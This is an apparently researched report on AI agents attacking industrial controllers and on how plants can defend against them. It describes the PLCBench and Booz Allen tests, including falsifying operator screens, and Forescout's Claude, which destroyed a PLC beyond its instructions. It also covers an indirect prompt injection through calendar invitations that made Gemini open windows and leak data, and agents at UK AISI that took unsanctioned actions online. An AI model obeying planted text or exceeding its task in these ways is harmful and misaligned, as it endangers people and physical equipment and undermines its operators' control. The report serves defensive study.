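2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

On that trend, the best open-weight models could handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the best commercial models could. This conversion is rough and comes from tests of software and network skills that didn't involve industrial processes.

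If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in capability.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude Opus, but extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed. On AISI's 32-step office range, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models.

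### Real controllers and simulated processes

A simulated network may leave out the quirks of commercial equipment. A hardware-in-the-loop test includes many of them by connecting real controllers to a simulated physical process. For example, a computer calculates the water level in a simulated tank and sends it to a real PLC as though it came from a sensor. The PLC runs its usual program and produces a valve command, which the computer uses to calculate the next water level, and the cycle repeats. Because the tank is simulated, an overflow causes no physical damage.

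PLCBench, a study published by Zhou and colleagues in August 2026, is the most informative test of this kind. The team paired each of four commercial PLCs with each of four processes: a single tank, a heater, a process in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. Each of five models tried all 16 combinations three times, for 240 runs in total.

In each run, the agent had one hour and 100 actions to bring about a harmful state, such as an overfull tank. It was given a network connection to the PLC, the PLC's address, the type of process, some current readings and public software for communicating with controllers. It was not told which message format this PLC used, what each stored value did or how the control program worked.

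Before the runs, the team left each process alone for an hour to confirm that it stayed stable, and checked that a script written with inside knowledge could produce the harmful state. These checks made it unlikely that the equipment was to blame for a failed run. The team scored the runs by applying fixed rules to separate recordings of the network traffic and the process, and ignored what the agent claimed to have done. This matters because language models sometimes report success when they have failed.

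### Where the 240 runs stopped

Zhou and colleagues divided the attack into six stages.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the service through which the PLC exchanges data | 191 | 49 |
| Get a valid reading from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Change any stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Change a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Keep the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
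| Keep it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

The overall success rate, measured at the final stage, was 31.3%. In the early failures, the agents often couldn't work out how to set up the connection, and most of these failures had little to do with the physical process. Of the 98 runs that never got a valid reading, 96 involved the same two PLCs, and only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever read data from either of them.

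This difficulty is not a reliable safeguard, because it disappears once a model can use an unfamiliar format or an attacker supplies the right connection details. In a separate experiment, the team replaced the four PLCs with software versions that all used one common message format. All 60 runs then got as far as changing a value that the process used.

After getting a valid reading, the agents almost always managed to change something. The team had configured the PLCs to accept changes, so this step would be harder at a plant that restricts who may write to its controllers, though earlier attacks have shown that many plants don't.

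Controlling the process was harder. In 62 runs the agent changed a relevant value but did not sustain the harmful state. Sometimes the control loop corrected the disturbance, or protective logic in the PLC acted against it. Among runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank and 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. The linked tanks were harder because the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range, and water moving through the system affected both.

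Better information helped the agents considerably at this stage. The team repeated 90 of the runs, giving the agents more physical measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, success rose from 38 of 86 (44.2%) to 57 of 89 (64.0%). Every one of these runs got a valid reading in both conditions, so the improvement did not come from easier access to the controller. The extra data apparently helped the agents understand what their changes were doing. An intruder who copies a plant's live measurements may therefore be preparing to interfere with the plant as well as spy on it, even if nothing there has changed yet.

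### One model far ahead of the others

The 31.3% average combines very different results.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 |

An attacker would presumably choose the best model available, so 79% is a better guide than 31.3% to what someone could have achieved in this laboratory. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations, but all three times with only nine. It sustained the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro could often disturb a process but rarely held it in the intended state.

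These results probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026. GPT 5.5 was available in April, and the Astra models later passed an office-network test that GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT 5.5, had failed. Nobody has published PLCBench results for the Astra models. They might still fail on the linked tanks, but GPT 5.5 had only ten failures left to improve on.

The study does not show that these models could wreck a plant. Its processes were simplified, and Zhou and colleagues did not model damage to equipment. Keeping the level in a tank above its safe limit for 30 seconds might or might not cause an overflow, depending on the plant. In some tests, the harmful state began before the point at which the PLC's protective logic would act, so an agent could succeed without triggering it. That logic was also part of the same controller's program, whereas a real plant with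 dangerous processes should have a separate safety system. Operators at a real plant would also have had time to react, since the runs lasted half an hour on average.

### An attack adapted to another controller

The PLCBench agents gave a controller false values through its ordinary data service. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the controller's firmware can go further and run their own program on it. Such attacks are rare, partly because they require detailed knowledge of the particular device.

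The security vendor Forescout tested whether AI could supply some of that knowledge. Its researchers had a working attack on one PLC model and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same maker. They gave Anthropic's Claude the original attack, a copy of the second model's firmware and a connection to a physical unit. Forescout's account makes clear that the two devices were different models, although Cybersecurity Dive describes them as the same.

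Claude soon crashed the second PLC but took much longer to gain control of it. The model followed false leads and analysed unrelated code, and one session produced an attack that did not work. A researcher steered it away from dead ends, supplied parts of the decoded firmware and eventually switched to a stronger version of Claude. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74. After the main problem was solved, Claude went from a harmless test program to two working ones in 12 minutes. These only made the PLC send messages over the network.

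The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack into a program for controlling the PLC remotely. While testing one version, Claude wrote to a part of the PLC's permanent memory that the device needed, and it never worked again.

Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the PLC working. The test involved only one expert and one device, so it doesn't show how much the model would help other people. It does show that Claude struggled with understanding a closed device from the outside, not with general programming. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were weaker than the best models available when it published the results in September 2026.

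The broken PLC is also relevant to the risk of AI agents acting outside their instructions, because Claude had permission to experiment on the device but nobody had asked it to destroy anything. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. An agent asked to check a company's controllers for flaws could make the same kind of mistake on equipment that is running a pump.

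### A robotic arm in Virginia

The consultancy Booz Allen built the most realistic of these tests at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The setup imitated a factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network was divided into zones, like a working factory's. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

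The models started with only the boundaries of the networks and no engineering documents. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defences. Another found a server with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. It determined that it could use the server both to send commands to the PLCs and to falsify what operators saw, the combination that made Stuxnet hard to notice.

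The models also made mistakes and recovered from them. One edited the wrong version of an operator's screen, noticed that nothing had changed and found the right one. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models down or flagged some of their activity. A PLC at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often got around these obstacles, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' normal message formats.

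A model can fail several times before it reaches a goal, so achieving all eight objectives does not mean that every attempt succeeded. Booz Allen also required a person to approve any physical action, which prevented accidents and gave the models no technical help, but no operator tried to stop them during the test. Booz Allen is a contractor that sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its results would be more convincing if another laboratory had repeated them.

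### What counted as success

| Test | Where the models started | What counted as success | What could stop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frenos | With information about a target and some assumed access | A plan that would work in a simulation | Errors in their own plan |
| Cooling Tower | Inside a simulated network | Completing all seven steps | The barriers built into the network, but no defenders |
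| Zero Energy | Closer to the internal systems than AISI intended, without passwords | Administrative control of the research computers | Stronger access controls and automated security software |
| PLCBench | Connected to a real PLC | A harmful state in a simulated process for 30 seconds | The control loop and protective logic in the PLC |
| Forescout | Connected to a real PLC, with a working attack on a similar one | Running a program on the PLC | The difficulty of understanding the device |
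| Booz Allen | At the edge of a laboratory factory network | Eight objectives, including moving a robotic arm | Firewalls, segmentation, security software and device settings |

The 90% rate in the Frenos study is the least informative result about physical harm, although it has attracted the most attention. If an agent has a 90% chance of carrying out each step of a correct ten-step plan, it completes the whole plan only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), unless it can recover from errors. The range tests and Booz Allen's experiment suggest that the best models can often recover from errors.

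PLCBench gives the best evidence on whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into a physical effect, because it measured what happened to the process. It did not test how an attacker reaches the PLC. Booz Allen's test covered more of that route and used physical equipment, but Booz Allen published much less about how often the models failed. Multiplying the two tests' results together would be wrong because they used different equipment and models.

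### The missing operator

Real plants differ from these laboratories in many ways. A common argument is that attackers most need knowledge of the physical process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says this knowledge is scarce, whereas sending a command to a controller has been easy for years. An intruder who destroyed an Israeli food producer's refrigeration compressors apparently understood which valve positions would ruin them. Whoever wrote a piece of malware aimed at Israeli waterworks never finished the part that would have opened a valve.

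PLCBench weakens this argument somewhat, because it suggests that agents can work out some of what attackers once had to know in advance. Its agents started without knowing which stored value did what, and they found out by repeatedly changing a value and watching the process. A large chemical plant is far more complicated than four tanks, so an agent would need many more experiments there and might never learn enough.

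The most important gap is therefore probably that nobody responded to those experiments. On a live plant, a trial change can move a gauge needle, set off an alarm or spoil a batch. Operators may correct it without suspecting an attack, or they may disconnect the controller, which would stop the agent from learning more. Zhou and colleagues left the effect of operators to future work.

GPT 5.5's successful PLCBench runs needed a median of 38 actions. If each action had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the agent, a 38-action run would have about a 46% chance of finishing (0.98^38). With a 5% chance of detection per action, that would fall to about 14%. The real detection rates are unknown, and a careful agent would make fewer visible changes than one that loses nothing by being noticed. It might also start by falsifying what the operators' screens show.

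Independent safety equipment would further reduce the danger in plants that have it. But many connected devices have no separate safety system and nobody monitoring them. The French refrigerators warmed for hours before staff noticed, and operators at the Polish heating plant at first blamed their contractors. At a small pumping station that nobody visits overnight, an agent might have almost as much freedom to experiment as it had in the laboratory.

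## AI systems that operate devices themselves

An AI system that runs a plant with the owner's permission does not have to break in. If it goes wrong, it has to be stopped by the limits the owner has placed on it or, if those fail, by the alarms, operators and safety systems that would also have to stop an intruder. People already rely on systems with this kind of permission in data centres, homes and insulin pumps.

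### From advice to direct control

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners define AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic in a programmable logic controller (PLC), although they focus on machine learning, language models and agents. How much authority a system has matters more for safety than whether it counts as AI.

| Authority | Example in use | Type of software | What happens before anything moves |
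| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises an operator | Google's data-centre cooling system of 2016 | Neural networks trained on sensor data | Staff decide whether to follow the advice |
| Writes controller code | Siemens' assistant for engineers | Language model | An engineer reviews, tests and loads the code |
| Adjusts targets within limits | Google's cooling system of 2018 | Neural networks | The local control system checks each target |
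| Acts directly | Automated insulin pump | Conventional control algorithm | The pump applies its dose limits |
| Acts directly | Home assistant such as Google's Gemini | Language model | The user may have to confirm |

In 2016 Google's cooling system recommended settings to staff, and Google reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system set targets itself. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible changes and discards those with uncertain predictions. The local control system then checks the chosen targets against limits that the operators have set. Google reported average savings of about 30% and said it had deliberately confined the system to a narrow range, giving up some savings for reliability.

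Automated insulin pumps work without a language model. Tandem's Control-IQ software, for example, predicts the user's glucose half an hour ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin. If it predicts a high reading, it can add a correction dose at most once an hour, and it delivers only 60% of the calculated amount to leave a margin for error.

In industry, language models are usually further from the machinery than predictive models are. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically run on the plant network, where they look for early signs of faults, while language models typically run on the business network, possibly with data exported from the plant. Language models often control devices more directly in homes, where an assistant built on one may be able to open a window or turn on a boiler. In industry, too, they may move closer to the machinery. The US National Security Agency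 said in October 2026 that organisations were increasingly adding AI to operational technology (OT), according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, which gives no figures.

### A wrong command in the right format

An AI system can cause harm by being wrong. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security gives the example of a water treatment plant where a language model misreads some odd sensor values and its recommendation leads to a change in the chemical dose. The water gets the wrong dose even though no one has broken in and every security check works as intended.

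Rare events make such errors more likely. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that responds to intrusions in industrial networks. The agent learned from 14 days of traffic and uses six counts of network messages to decide whether to reboot a live process. Those 14 days probably included no annual shutdown and may have included no major maintenance, so either could look suspicious to the agent. If such an agent made one decision a minute and mistook normal traffic for an attack once in 10,000 decisions, it would reboot a healthy process about 53 times a year.

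Systems that only give advice have the same problem in a milder form. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If 10 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, a model that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones will produce about 59 alarms:

correct alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

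Only about 15% of the alarms are right, and a maintenance team that has checked a few dozen healthy generators may ignore the next alarm. The agencies tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, but do not say how rare false alarms should be.

An agent can also follow its instructions too literally. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

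### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

An attacker can also mislead the system. A conventional controller reads numbers, so the attacker has to give it a false reading or setting. A language model also reads text, and it receives its user's instructions and any outside material as one stream of words. Developers train models to give priority to the user, but no method yet reliably separates the user's instructions from the outside material. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model may mistake for instructions it should follow. It is called indirect when the attacker plants that text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a maintenance report.

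In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested indirect prompt injection on Gemini in its web and mobile apps and in Google Assistant. They assumed that the attacker had a laptop and the victim's email address but no expertise in machine learning, and could send an invitation or an email or share a file. Text planted in one of these took effect when the victim asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what was on their calendar that week. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

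Three of the study's 14 scenarios involved household devices. Gemini opened an apartment's windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights, none of which the user had asked for. In other scenarios it deleted an appointment, revealed the user's location, sent meeting titles to an outside server and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

Google had tried to separate the assistant's parts, so that the one that read the calendar could not operate the windows. However, that part passed what it read, including text from a stranger, to a central model that could send commands to every part and therefore control the house's devices.

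The researchers showed that the attack was possible, but they give no success rate. They also include a disinformation attack that someone else had demonstrated earlier, and a self-spreading email attack that they describe only as something attackers could build. Some users' calendar settings would have blocked an invitation from a stranger, but they would be less effective against a former partner or colleague, who might also have more reason to open a particular person's windows.

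### The risk ratings and Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by its likely impact and how easy it was to carry out. They scored ease from 0 to 3 on each of six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim had to do. They then repeated the scoring, assuming Google had adopted the defences they proposed.

before = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5, or "very likely"

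after = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17, or "unlikely"

Without the defences, ten of the 14 scenarios (71%, although the paper gives 73%) had a high, very high or critical risk. With them, the risk from opening the windows fell from critical to medium, and the risk from the boiler and lights fell from high to low.

The researchers based the lower ratings on their estimates of how hard an attack would become, and did not repeat the attacks to check them. One more point on any factor would have raised the windows' score to 1.33, above the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and made the risk high on the study's scale.

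The team reported its findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive operations, including those that control devices, improved its handling of suspicious links and added software that looks for planted instructions. Google says in a statement printed in the paper that it reran the original attacks along with many variations and that the defences held. The statement also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had video of them.

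Filters that look for planted text are vulnerable to repeated attempts, because an attacker can send another invitation with almost no effort. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 100 different versions, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), assuming each version has an independent chance. A good filter would detect the pattern and lower that probability, but a filter still should not be the only defence for a device that can hurt someone.

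### Agents that went beyond their task

During tests in 2026, AI agents reached external organisations without authorisation. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by two models being tested at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents involving their own models days earlier. The institute knew of no real-world harm, and no public account of these incidents reports any effect on physical equipment.

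The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards, given them internet access and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. A plant owner would presumably leave the safeguards on, but the other two conditions could easily arise in ordinary use, for instance if a contractor connected an agent to both the internet and the plant and described only the job. The controller that Claude disabled in Forescout's laboratory shows that an agent can break equipment without intending to attack it.

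### How four safeguards handle the three failures

| Safeguard | The system errs | Someone misleads it | It exceeds its task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard limits outside the model | Cap the size of the error | Cap what the attacker can order | Hold if the agent cannot change them |
| Human approval | Works if the person has time and separate information | Can expose a request that makes no sense | Works if the agent cannot skip it |
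| Read-only access | Leaves bad advice as the main danger | Prevents false commands but not leaks | Works if the network enforces it |
| Fallback to manual control | Shortens the harm once someone notices | Shortens the harm once someone notices | Works if the agent cannot block it |

A hard limit is the most general of these protections because it does not depend on why a command is wrong. Suppose a water company lets an AI system set the chlorine dose, but a separate controller rejects any dose below 0.5 or above 2 milligrams per litre. Neither a mistake nor a planted instruction can then make the system exceed the US limit for chlorine in drinking water, which is 4 milligrams per litre.

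The system can still choose a harmful dose within the range. After a storm washes bacteria into the reservoir, the water might need 1.5 milligrams per litre, and a system that stays at 0.5 could make people ill. Raising the lower limit to 1.5 would waste chlorine on most days and leave the system little to decide. A separate sensor measuring the chlorine left in the treated water would detect the error, as long as its alarm does not pass through the same AI system.

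The limit also must be somewhere the AI cannot edit it. This is easy when the AI only sends targets to a controller, but harder when it writes the controller's code, because the limit may be a line in that code. An engineer approving 300 lines of generated code would then have to notice that the limit is missing. A fixed limit in a separate device, such as the float switch on a water tank, avoids this problem.

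### When approval becomes automatic

Asking a person to approve each action works best when there are few actions. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day, often while its user is asleep. Google's cooling system also acts every five minutes, and Google's staff found even its earlier recommendations burdensome. Systems like these have to rely on limits on their actions instead of approval for each one.

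Approval can also fail at a much slower pace. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 400 of the 480 minutes. If only one request in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see a bad one about once in five shifts, and by then will be in the habit of clicking "yes" after hundreds of correct requests. The company then has a signature for every action but little review. If it requires approval for only the five most consequential actions in each shift, the checks take ten minutes.

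ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend sorting an agent's actions by likely impact and by how easily they can be reversed. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one would not ask for approval.

The person approving an AI's request also needs information that does not come from the AI, because the AI's summary may contain the same mistake as the request. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

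Google's fix for Gemini also depends on confirmation from the user. This should stop many attacks, because a request to open the windows looks strange to someone who has just asked about a meeting. It will stop fewer if the assistant asks so often that people stop reading the requests. To reduce the number of requests, Nassi and colleagues propose that the assistant work out what it would do with and without the outside material, and ask the user only if the answers differ. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, though they left it out of their risk scores because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. A further button could reverse some actions afterwards, such as opening a window, but not others, such as delivering insulin.

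### Access that only reads

An AI system that can read a plant's data but cannot send anything back cannot operate the equipment, even if it makes mistakes. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends out selected data and the AI has no permanent access to the plant. An agent on the office network might still try to reach the plant, so the network itself has to block it, because an instruction to "only read" does not.

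Owners do not always know which kind of access their AI systems have. Respondents to the SANS survey were unsure about the access in about a quarter of operational AI deployments.

With read-only access, a person has to carry out each change, so the owner gives up savings of the kind Google reported. Read-only access also does not protect the data. CISA and its partners warn that gathering a plant's readings in one place gives an attacker material for planning physical damage, and that a model trained on short-lived readings may retain some of that information long after the plant would have discarded it.

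### Going back to manual control

If the AI fails, a plant can return to its ordinary automation, and if that also fails, people can operate the valves by hand. Returning to automation is much easier than changing to manual control. Google's cooling system switches to conventional rules when a problem arises, and an insulin pump can go back to a pre-set flow. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds in advance for switching to a system without AI, so that nobody has to debate the decision during an emergency.

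The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Some of the others could presumably still run part of the plant after that. The limit still matters because manual work kept the 2015 outage in Ukraine short.

AI may also weaken this ability over time. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, and Kelley notes that power plants and water utilities are already losing experienced workers to retirement. An owner can test the manual fallback by switching the AI off for a planned shift and letting the staff run the process, and an owner unwilling to try this cannot count on the fallback.

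### The official guidance and its critics

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance for owners of critical infrastructure who are adding AI to operational technology (OT). BP, several security vendors and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it, so the agencies also want vendors to disclose AI features and let owners switch them off.

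The May 2026 guidance covers agents built on language models, mainly in office IT. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and preventing it from altering its logs. They also recommend having agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. They write that owners should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

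These recommendations fit the three failures well, but neither document is binding. The advice on agents is also in some tension with the agencies' observation that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, which are hard to describe as low-risk tasks. The agencies don't explain what an organisation that already depends on an agent for such work should do first.

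The agencies also suggest that a second agent check the first one's work. Two agents built on the same model are not independent safeguards, however, because the same planted sentence may mislead both. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can mislead others that trust it.

Most of the published reaction to the OT guidance has come from security specialists and vendors, with much less from people who run plants. The specialist Maesschalck, quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, argues that adding AI will fail unless owners fix older problems first. Some devices cannot supply the data AI needs, and some owners have no complete list of their equipment, which makes it hard to predict how a new system will interact with the rest. This seems right, and it applies to the safeguards too, since an owner cannot limit access to a controller they don't know about.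 The same article includes the more hopeful view that engineers can cite the guidance when they object to an unsafe project. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the security vendor e2e-assure warns that OT security lags behind official advice.

Some in the industry want more AI in plants, at least for defence. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure operators, government and security companies for *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026). One of the paper's three sets of recommendations to Congress and the US administration covers enabling AI-based defences in OT. A defence that only alerts staff can stay within the cautious limits of the official guidance. One that reboots equipment by itself needs the same hard limits as any other system that controls a plant, because a reboot stops the process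 even if there was no attacker.

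## Protecting plants and their networks

The official guidance on AI in plants assumes that the owner knows who and what can reach the equipment. Many owners don't, and finding out takes much the same work whether the threat is a person, a person using AI or an AI agent that has strayed from its task. The current official list of defences for US plants is in the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, but the NSA and its partners told owners of every make of PLC to apply the parts that fit their equipment.

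### Listing the devices and disconnecting them

Every later protective measure depends on the inventory, though an inventory alone does not block any stage of an attack. Besides a count of devices, the advisory asks owners to compare the software on each controller with a trusted backup copy, find controllers that outsiders could reach through another machine, and list every computer that can reprogram a controller. An intruder who takes over one of those computers has the maker's own tools. Inventories usually fail by going out of date, for example when a contractor adds a modem without telling anyone.

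The list also shows which firmware is old. The agencies want owners to update the most exposed controllers first, after testing each update away from the running plant. That can mean waiting for a planned outage, but Hitachi (2026), which makes industrial control systems, points out that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is announced and when attackers first use it. An owner who can do only one thing this week should probably disconnect the controller, because that also protects it from flaws nobody has announced.

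Taking a controller off the public internet blocks the first step of an attack, reaching the device. This measure also has the clearest measured result. In October 2024 Censys, a company that indexes devices on the internet, found just under 400 control screens for American water systems online. Anyone could view 264 of them, and 40 accepted commands without a password. Censys told the screens' vendor and the EPA, which contacted the utilities. *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (Wright, 2026) reports that by May 2025 fewer than 6% could still be viewed or operated without a password. Wright manages an engineering programme at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. All the screens used the same software, so one vendor could help hundreds of utilities at once. That would not work for a mixture of old controllers from many makers.

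Disconnection no longer protects equipment if someone reconnects it because staff still need to monitor a distant tank. Disconnection can also be incomplete, as at the smaller Polish heating plant, where the attackers got in through a private mobile network.

### Zones, conduits and one-way gateways

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security, gives owners a method for dividing a plant's network into zones. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and zones are connected by conduits, which have rules about what may pass through them. A waterworks might put its office computers in one zone, its operators' screens in a second, its pump controllers in a third and the equipment that stops a chlorine overdose in a fourth. The conduit between the screens and the pump controllers would carry readings and set points, and no conduit would connect the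 office to the pump controllers.

The owner then gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills, level 3 against one with sophisticated means and industrial knowledge, and level 4 against one who also has extensive resources. The scale is based on the assumption that industrial knowledge is scarce. If a language model can supply much of that knowledge, some attackers whom an owner would have placed at level 2 may now belong at level 3.

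The advisory recommends a buffer network between the office and the plant. The plant sends its production figures to a server in the buffer, and managers read them there, so no office computer needs to contact a controller. This stops an intruder in the office network from crossing into the plant, provided the rules on what can pass through the buffer stay strict. In practice, staff add exceptions for urgent repairs and forget to remove them, or an engineer plugs one laptop into both networks. The agencies therefore tell owners to check for unauthorised routes between the two networks.

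A one-way gateway enforces the separation with hardware. An optical fibre runs from a light source on the plant side to a light detector on the office side. The office side has no light source, so nothing can travel back, whatever software an intruder controls. Ordinary network programs need a reply to each message, so software on the plant side imitates the replies, and software on the office side rebuilds a copy of the plant's data for managers to query. The agencies suggest these gateways for the databases that store a plant's past readings.

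A one-way gateway in front of the Mexican utility's control systems would have let an intruder read the data but not send commands, even with the right password. It would also block the owner's remote repairs and any AI service that adjusts the plant from the cloud. If the owner adds a second, two-way connection for those jobs, an intruder can use it too. The gateway also would not stop an infected USB drive that someone carries into the control room.

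### Remote access and permission to write

Vendors and integrators often need remote access, and the agencies want every remote login to require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device. Owners can also switch the connection on only for scheduled work. If a vendor needs four hours a month, this reduces the time the connection is open from about 730 hours a month to four.

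This protects against the first two links, reaching the device and getting it to accept a message. It fails when an integrator's account stays active after the contract ends, or when an operator opens the connection for a caller who sounds familiar. The agencies also ask owners to send the advisory to their contractors.

Write restrictions limit what someone who has already reached a controller can change. Many controllers can require a password, accept programming only from approved computers, or allow reading but block changes. The advisory recommends all of these where the controller model supports them, and tells owners to switch off web pages and message formats that the plant does not use. An intruder who controls an approved computer can still get past these restrictions.

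Some controllers also have a physical switch, often turned with a key. In the "run" position, the controller rejects new programs sent over the network, so someone has to go to the cabinet to change its logic. At the Saudi petrochemical plant that Triton infected in 2017, staff had left the safety controllers' switch in the position that allows programming. Engineers do this to avoid walking to the cabinet. An alarm that sounds whenever the switch is out of the run position would help if someone responds to it.

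The switch protects against less than owners might expect, because it usually still lets operators change set points from their screens, which they need to do all day. The AI agents in PLCBench disturbed processes by changing stored values, so a locked switch might not have stopped them. It would have been more useful against the attackers who rewrote the logic of Rockwell controllers.

### Watching for unusual commands

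If an intruder gets past these barriers, monitoring can give staff time to act before a change does harm. It therefore helps defend against the third and fourth links, changing something that matters and overcoming the safeguards. Plant traffic is easier to monitor than office traffic because a controller normally exchanges the same kinds of message with the same few machines. The agencies advise recording normal activity and looking for anything that differs, such as a change at night, a change with no matching work order, or a command from a computer that has never sent one before. The AI-written Siemens scripts were disguised as monitoring tools, but monitoring does not require changing settings, so an attempt to change one would be a warning sign.

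Many intruders go unnoticed for a long time. *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026) describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, spent at least nine months inside the water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. Wright agrees with Dragos that owners need to detect attacks as well as prevent them, but adds that most small and rural water systems have little or no ability to detect an attack and no money to improve that ability.

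Much of the work of monitoring a plant's controllers is checking false alarms. Suppose the controllers receive 2,000 legitimate changes a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff then get 20 false alarms a day, and checking them at 15 minutes each takes five hours. If a real intruder appears once every five years, staff will get about 36,500 false alarms in that time.

If better rules let the software flag only one legitimate change in 100,000, staff get a false alarm about every 50 days. An owner can get closer to that rate by scheduling maintenance and recording every planned change, which takes staff time but no new software. However, an intruder who sends ordinary-looking commands during maintenance may then escape notice.

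### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation limits the harm when other defences fail. Tisdale reports that staff in Arkansas City, Kansas, had to switch to manual control because of a cyberattack in September 2024, and that staff at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, had to do so for several hours because of ransomware in spring 2026. Wright credits manual operation with keeping water flowing during many attacks and calls it one of the benefits of old equipment. A utility that replaces hand-operated valves with motorised ones may lose this protection without noticing.

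The joint guidance that the advisory directs owners to follow includes manual operation, although the advisory's own steps do not. The American Water Works Association, an industry body, suggests a "Day without Automation" exercise, in which staff work out how they would run the system if its computers were unavailable or wrong. CISA has begun a programme, CI Fortify, that trains owners to cut outside connections in a crisis and keep operating by hand.

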